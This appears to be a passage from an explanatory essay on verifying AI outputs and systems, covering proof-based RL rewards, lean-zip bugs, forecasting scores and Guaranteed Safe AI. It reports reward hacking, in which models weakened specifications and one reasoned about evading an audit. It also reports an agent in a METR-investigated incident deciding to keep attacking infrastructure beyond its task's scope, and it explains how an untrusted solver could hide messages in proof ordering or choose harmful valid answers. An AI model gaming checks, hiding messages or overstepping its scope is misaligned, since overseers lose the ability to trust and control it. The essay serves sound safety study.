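Training gives a model a strong incentive to find or create gaps like the missing multiset line. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write both the code and the proof for a given specification. Their main experiments used DafnyBench, a collection of nearly 800 human-written programs.

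Most attempts fail early in training, so Ma and colleagues gave partial credit for the share of proof obligations that the verifier could prove:

$$\Omega=\frac{\sum_c w_c\,r_c}{\sum_c w_c}$$

$r_c$ is the share of conditions proved in category $c$, and $w_c$ is its weight. When the model writes the code, conditions on its results have weight 1, and safety conditions, such as staying within an array, have weight 0.5. If one of a program's two result conditions and all of its safety conditions are proved, the program earns (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1)/1.5, or about 0.67. A complete proof adds 2.

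The model could cheat by weakening the specification, excluding difficult inputs, or telling the verifier to assume what it was supposed to prove. To catch all three, an audit compares every clause of the submitted specification with the original and searches the program for unproved assumptions. Changing the specification loses 1 point and adding an assumption loses 3, so a cheating program always scores below an honest partial attempt. The number of obligations is fixed before the model starts, so the model earns nothing by adding a loop invariant that is easy to prove, such as "true".

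After training, a model with 35 billion parameters solved 93.5% of the held-out DafnyBench tasks, up from 66.1%. With a pass-or-fail reward, it reached only 71.0%. Both trained scores are slightly inflated because they come from the checkpoints that did best on the held-out tasks, but that can't explain a gap of more than 20 points between them. The 93.5% also includes help from a second model trained only to write proofs, and without it the score was 88.7%. Neither model decides whether a program passes, so this is still model-free verification.

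The search for assumptions relies on a list of forbidden constructs, so it misses any that the list omits. In one attempt, the specification was impossible to satisfy and the model added an unproved assumption, which the verifier accepted but the audit caught. On its next turn, the model generated reasoning about whether a differently worded assumption would pass the audit. Such attempts became rare as training went on. The audit also prevents only the model from weakening the specification, and doesn't detect mistakes made by the person who wrote it. If that person had left the multiset line out of the sorting specification, the zero-filling program would earn full marks.

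In a second experiment, SWE-Proof takes bug reports from real Python projects and pairs each with a small, separate program that captures the behaviour a fix should have. The trained model had to write both a proved version of this program and a patch for the real project. The proof covered only the small program, so it did not directly show that the patch was correct. The model completed the proof for 88.1% of the held-out problems, but only 72.5% of its patches passed the project's tests.

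### What the proofs of lean-zip left out

Early in 2026, Claude converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean with little human guidance. The Lean version, lean-zip, passed zlib's existing tests. Claude also proved that for any data under a gigabyte, at every compression level, decompressing the compressed data returns the original. De Moura, who announced the result, explains that the size limit only made the proof easier. A version of the theorem in slides from Lean's developers (2026) replaces the gigabyte limit with a maximum that the user sets.

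The theorem is about a round trip, so it has the same kind of gap as the sorting specification. A compressor and decompressor that both left the data unchanged would satisfy it. The existing tests make that failure very unlikely, but the theorem also covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, not damaged or malicious ones.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip in April 2026. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified, and asked it to look for faults. Claude ran the code about 105 million times on automatically generated inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two faults outside the proofs.

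The first bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives. A ZIP file includes a record of how much data it contains, and the program reserved that much memory without checking whether the recorded size was correct. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program crash. Nobody had written a specification for this part, so there was no stated property to prove.

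The second fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes, using the extra 24 for bookkeeping. Computers usually store such sizes as 64-bit numbers, which start again from zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so if n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum became 23. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes and could write far more than that into them, an error that attackers can sometimes use to take control of a program. Proofs about lean-zip assume that the runtime works, so they couldn't rule out this fault. Lean's release notes (2026) for 14 April list a fix that makes the runtime report an out-of-memory error instead.

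De Moura's announcement says that testing provides confidence, while proof provides a guarantee. This holds for the functions the theorem describes, and the clean result on the verified code supports it, but ordinary testing found both faults in code that no proof covered. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (2026) describes a compiler that Claude Code wrote and proved correct in Lean, and says the proofs remove any need to examine the verified code. John Levine, who shared the abstract with a compilers discussion group, took this to mean that nobody has to test anything and called the claim "a wee bit aggressive". His criticism seems fair given the lean-zip results.

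### Experiments and forecasts

Some claims have no mathematical specification, but an experiment can decide them. If a model proposes a new battery material, researchers can agree in advance that a battery made with it must keep at least 80% of its capacity after 1,000 charges, then build one and test it. No learned model has to judge the result. At two charges a day, though, the test takes over a year.

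Measurements are also noisy, so an experiment has a false acceptance rate like any other imperfect check. If a drug trial has a 2.5% chance of passing a useless drug, about 25 of 1,000 useless drugs will pass. Repeating the trial on those 25 would leave about one, but would take more time and more patients.

A fixed rule can score a forecast once the outcome is known. Suppose a model gives a bill a 70% chance of becoming law by 30 June. A common score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the bill passes by then and 0 if it doesn't. The forecast scores 0.09 if the bill passes and 0.49 if it fails, and lower scores are better. One outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because a 70% forecast allows for both results. It takes roughly 350 questions per forecaster to distinguish one who is right 70% of the time from one who is right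 60% of the time.

Making a forecast checkable can also change the question. "Will this policy help the economy?" has no agreed test, so a forecaster might instead ask "Will unemployment be below 4% next December?", which does have one. But unemployment could fall for reasons unrelated to the policy.

### Which costs recasting moves and which it removes

Once a task has a sound check, nobody needs to trust the model that produced the answer or read its work line by line. A developer can switch to a cheaper model or rewrite the code completely, and the same check still applies.

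Someone still has to produce the evidence. In Necula's scheme, the producer does this difficult work once, and every recipient can then check the evidence quickly. Writing proofs for software used to take so much work that few projects tried. Proofs also had to be maintained, because a change to the code could break them. ImperialViolet (2026), a blog whose author used language models to build a decompressor in Lean, suggests that AI can take over much of this maintenance. Any valid proof will do, even an inelegant one.

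People still have to decide what to require, and that work can grow. The median specification has 16 lines in DafnyBench and 117 in SWE-Proof, where it covers a single change to a project. Models can draft specifications, but Ma and colleagues cite studies in which model-written specifications were too weak. De Moura expects engineers to spend more of their time on specifications. He adds that a specification for a voting system or a medical device contains value judgements, which a proof can't settle.

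Many tasks can be recast only in part. Gundawar and colleagues distinguish hard constraints, such as whether a flight exists, from soft ones, such as style and personal preference. A program can reject every impossible itinerary, but the traveller or a learned judge with a rubric must still choose among the rest.

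## Is an output safe to use because it passed the check?

A fixed check can establish that an output meets a stated criterion, but the criterion may not capture what people want, and using the output may still do harm.

Suppose a company looking for a drug asks an AI system for a molecule that binds strongly to a certain protein, and a laboratory test confirms that the proposed molecule does. The molecule may still be useless as a drug because it also binds to many other proteins.

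An output can also be exactly what someone wants and still do harm. If a thief asks for the prime factors of a bank's RSA key, multiplying them confirms the answer, and the thief can then impersonate the bank. Sometimes nobody can foresee the harm. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives the example of a system that helps a pharmaceutical company optimise a protein interaction for a treatment. If a new pathogen is later found to rely on a closely related interaction, the same capability could become dangerous, even though the company's specification was right and the result met it.

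Outputs that are harmless individually can cause harm together. A navigation program could give each of 10,000 drivers the shortest route across a city and jam a street by sending them all down it. Großmann similarly argues that whole AI systems can each behave as intended and still harm society through their interactions.

### Untrusted solvers and the freedom they keep

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, have long hoped to get useful work from systems they don't trust by giving them problems with checkable solutions. In his 2010 blog post *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Paul Christiano considered asking a hostile system for solutions that a program can verify, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but warned that a valid proof could still contain a hidden threat.

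AI has since supplied such a proof, which would be just as valid if it had come from a hostile source. But if a problem has many correct answers, a solver may still be able to choose which one to submit, even when the check rejects every wrong answer.

A check can leave many acceptable answers to choose from. Suppose guests must be seated at two tables so that nobody shares a table with someone they have quarrelled with. The guests fall into ten groups, with a chain of quarrels connecting everyone within a group and no quarrels between groups. Seating one member of a group determines where the rest of that group must sit, but each group can swap tables as a whole, so the check would accept 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different plans. A choice among N acceptable answers can carry log₂ N bits of information, which here is 10 bits. Someone who knew the code could therefore read a number from 0 to 1,023 from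 the seating plan.

A model that factors a number with two prime factors can choose only the order in which it lists them, and it loses that choice if the smaller factor must come first. It has far more choice when it writes a formal proof. If 20 of the proof's intermediate results don't depend on one another, the model can put them in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders. The order alone can then encode 61 bits, enough for seven characters of text, and a proof of millions of lines can hold much longer messages.

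A solver can also use this freedom to pick the answer with the worst side effects. Suppose each of 1,024 acceptable answers independently has a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Picking one at random carries a 0.1% risk. But there is a 64% chance that at least one of the answers is harmful, and a hostile solver that can recognise a harmful answer will choose it.

### Unique answers

The paper *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends a proposal discussed below, suggests proving that an answer is the only correct one. The solver can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information.

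Adding a rule can sometimes make an answer unique. The host could require that the guest whose name comes first alphabetically in each group sits at table 1. Only one of the 1,024 plans satisfies this rule, and it is quick to check. In other problems, the extra rule is much harder to check. If the rule asks for a formula's first satisfying assignment in numerical order, the checker must confirm that no earlier assignment works, and no short certificate for that is known in general.

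If a unique answer is impractical, a version of the same defence is to limit how much information the solver's choice of answer can carry. This gives a useful bound on the risk when harmful answers are rare. If each acceptable answer has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, a solver with 10 bits of choice can raise the risk to at most about one in a thousand. With 20 bits, the bound is above 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

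Another option is to discard the output and keep only the result of the check. A mathematician who wants to use the Riemann hypothesis only needs to know that a proof exists, so nobody has to read the 17 million lines that could contain a hidden message. This doesn't work when people need the output itself, as they do with a program or a drug.

None of these measures makes the answer itself harmless. The bank's key has only one pair of prime factors, and a thief can use them even though the solver had no choice about which factors to give. Declining to answer also conveys information. Over 100 questions, a solver that knows every answer could send 100 bits by choosing which questions to leave unanswered.

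### How many useful outputs can people formally verify?

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, worry that a language model trained to predict text might respond to a request for superhuman work by predicting what a malicious superintelligence would write. They think accepting only machine-checkable proofs is unlikely to work as a safeguard, because people know how to formally verify almost none of what they would ask a powerful AI to produce. They add that the verification would probably have vulnerabilities, especially if a person ever sees the output.

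By late 2026, the objection about verifiable outputs was much weaker for mathematics, where Lean had accepted AI-written proofs millions of lines long. Software was changing too. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* lists several commercial projects besides the compression library that Claude converted into Lean. Harmonic reported that its AI agent had fixed bugs in a C library for arithmetic with very large numbers and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original. SF-Tensor was describing PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia's graphics processors, in Lean so it could prove programs for those processors correct.

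These projects mostly concern outputs that already had a mathematical meaning. AI has greatly reduced the work of proving that an output meets a specification, but it has done less to help people decide what to specify. A legal strategy, a diagnosis or a plan for reforming schools still has no formal statement that captures what people want from it. The objection still holds for most kinds of output, although the exceptions have become much more valuable.

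It also holds for much research. Finding the right theorem to prove is often most of the work, and a proof checker can't help until somebody has stated one. An AI system could also propose the theorem, but people would then have to judge whether it was worth proving and what to do with it. A deceptive system could mislead them through its choice of theorems and definitions, even if every proof was valid.

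AI models found several bugs in proof kernels in 2026, so the warning about vulnerabilities was also right. Running several kernels reduces that risk, but it doesn't protect readers from a valid proof whose comments or structure manipulate them. People can avoid that only by not reading the proof.

### Checking a system instead of its outputs

An output check also does not show what a system did while producing the output, and even a perfect output would not undo harm done along the way. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. According to its record, one agent noted that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope of the task, but also that the task was impossible and other agents were carrying out such attacks, and concluded that it should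 continue.

To rule out such behaviour, people need to check the system itself. This is much harder than checking an output. If C(x, y) means that output y is acceptable for input x, an output check tests one pair. A guarantee about a system f requires

$$C(x,f(x)) \quad\text{for every input } x.$$

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses a definition of this kind, under which one violation on any input means the system lacks the property.

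A very small neural network shows what proving such a property involves. Many networks consist of units that compute max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. Two of these units can produce

$$f(x)=\max(0,x)-2\max(0,x-1).$$

Suppose safety requires f(x) to be at most 1 for every number x. Testing a million values can't prove this, but checking three cases can:

- If x is below 0, both units output 0, so f(x) = 0.
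- If x is between 0 and 1, only the first unit is active, so f(x) = x.
- If x is above 1, both are active, so f(x) = x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x.

The result does not exceed 1 in any of these cases. But each extra unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ of them. An input that breaks the rule is a short certificate that the network is unsafe, but in general there is no known short certificate that a network is safe.

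Großmann reports that deciding whether a network of these units has even a simple property is NP-complete. Agarwal (2026), whom Großmann cites, showed that deciding whether a system has a non-trivial alignment property is NP-hard for feed-forward networks, which pass data through a fixed series of layers, and undecidable for systems that can carry out any computation. Agarwal also showed that a finite number of observations cannot generally certify such a property when the possible inputs are unlimited.

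Undecidability doesn't apply to every AI system. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) points out that a feed-forward network always finishes after a fixed number of steps, so in principle people could check it completely. In practice, there are too many possible inputs to check. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible 100-token prompts.

As Großmann notes, these hardness results are also about the worst case, and particular systems or properties may be easy to verify. Young (2025), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, seems to overlook this. Young studies whether a system can find a consistent reading of rules with ambiguous words, such as "helpful", which could mean doing what users ask or serving their best interests. The general problem is NP-complete, and Young infers that a system that answers quickly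 can't have checked its reading completely. But the three ambiguous words in Young's own example have only eight combinations of meanings, which a computer can check almost instantly.

Size is a problem for today's large models even without the worst case. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for current verification tools. Treating the network's rounded numbers as exact real numbers would simplify the work, but Hatfield-Dodds thinks the conclusions would be irrelevant to the network that actually runs.

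People can often avoid verifying the network by adding a gate that checks each output and replaces any that fails with a harmless dummy output, such as "no answer". If the gate is sound and the network has no other way to affect the world, no unacceptable output gets through on any input. The proof covers only the gate, so it holds however large or opaque the network is. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* notes that dummy outputs can make a system less accurate, and that the main practical difficulty is defining which outputs are acceptable.

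### Guaranteed safe AI

That difficulty is greatest when acceptability depends on what an output will do in the physical world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose an approach with three parts. For an AI system that controls a power grid, they could be:

1. A world model, which describes mathematically what each action would do to the grid.
2. A safety specification, which says which effects are acceptable. It might require that no line ever carries more than its rated current.
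3. A verifier, which proves that the proposed actions meet the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that they don't.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide enough assurance. A million miles without an accident is good evidence about an autonomous car's accident rate on similar roads, but other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

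The verifier doesn't have to be a learned model, because a program of a few hundred lines can check the proof. But the other two parts can still involve learned models.

### Where trust in a learned model returns

Engineers can write a world model by hand when they understand the environment well, as they do for some aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues say this may be impossible for systems that deal with human users, the economy or sensitive ecosystems, in which case the world model must be learned or generated automatically. They rank world models by how much safety each would provide, and place a trained black-box simulator just above having no world model. Higher levels include models fully audited by human experts and models proved consistent with the laws of physics.

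The specification can also contain learned parts. For example, the rule "never injure a person" might rely on a neural network to determine what counts as a person or an injury. Even if the logic around the network were flawless, the proof would still depend on the network recognising people correctly.

A proof that relies on a learned world model shows only that an action is safe if the model's predictions are right. This is model-based verification even though the proof checker is an ordinary program, because a wrong prediction can lead the checker to accept a dangerous action. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for such errors. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each of n steps, a plan that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with probability at least

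$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

With ε = 0.1%, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Someone also has to establish ε, and a value obtained by testing the world model on past data may not apply to the plans the AI system proposes. A system that searches for plans the verifier will accept may find the unusual cases where the world model wrongly predicts safety, just as training against a learned reward model can find its errors.

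The best reply is to make the world model less precise. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* explains that a model needs to be accurate but not exact. For example, it might give only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature rather than predict its value. If this limit is correct and the specification allows anything up to 60, the guarantee holds. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour similarly. The model can include everything a pedestrian might do, rather than predict what they will do, and the verifier must show that the car is safe in every case.

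Requiring a car to be safe whatever a pedestrian two metres away does can remove the need to trust a learned prediction, but the car will then have to crawl past every busy pavement. To let it go faster, the check must exclude some of the pedestrian's possible movements, and the justification for excluding them may again come from a model fitted to data.

The same reply gives an example of a useful but unproved model. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation fitted to data. The hardest part to simulate was the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber, which the simulation approximated with three extra springs. The robot could beat most people, but nobody had proved a limit on the approximation's error. A monitor could compare the simulation's predictions with what happens and switch to a safer controller when they differ. This works if the monitor detects the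 difference while the backup can still prevent harm. That is easier in table tennis than in a plan whose effects appear years later.

### Criticism of the proposal

Hatfield-Dodds objects that someone still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough, and would rather spend the effort on directly identifying what could go wrong. Another criticism, quoted in the reply, concerns the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers had formally verified that the landing software would run correctly, but had no proof that the landing would succeed or that a transistor wouldn't fail.

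Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because other people can inspect and correct an explicit model. But an explicit assumption can still be false, and the advantage largely disappears if the world model is a neural network that nobody can interpret.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI system capable of carrying out dangerous plans reliably would need accurate predictions, so accurate world models must be possible. This supports the claim that such models could exist, but not that people could audit them. They accept that a model of human behaviour may have to sacrifice either accuracy or interpretability.

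The disagreement is clearest over proposals for machines that make DNA only after proving it safe. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since researchers don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does. The reply is that a guarantee against infection would not require simulating a whole body. A program could compare every protein a virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies.

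That is a much smaller problem, but the guarantee would still depend on a complete list of surface proteins and a model that never misses a dangerous interaction. If the model had learned to predict interactions from laboratory data, its error rate on known proteins would not show that it was right about a new one. The check also covers only infection, not other dangers such as toxins. The reply describes the idea as beyond current capabilities.

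The two sides agree more than they seem to. Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one method among several, and the reply says guaranteed safe AI isn't a promising way to build safe chatbots, because language is too open-ended. The reply recommends the approach for areas that scientists understand well and where small errors don't grow rapidly, such as power grids and supply chains.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this approach in a programme that Dalrymple launched. ARIA (2025) reported extending the programme's tools from the control of physical systems to other areas, including the verification of software and hardware. Its updated plan, *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, describes tools that would let fleets of AI agents produce formally verified work. On the programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA says it will apply the tools to cybersecurity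 and attributes the change to the rapid progress of AI, so the change isn't evidence that world models of physical systems had failed.

Guarantees are nevertheless easier to obtain for software. A program interacts mostly with other programs, whose rules people wrote down, so a world model needs to learn much less from data. The model must still include some of the physical world because, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.
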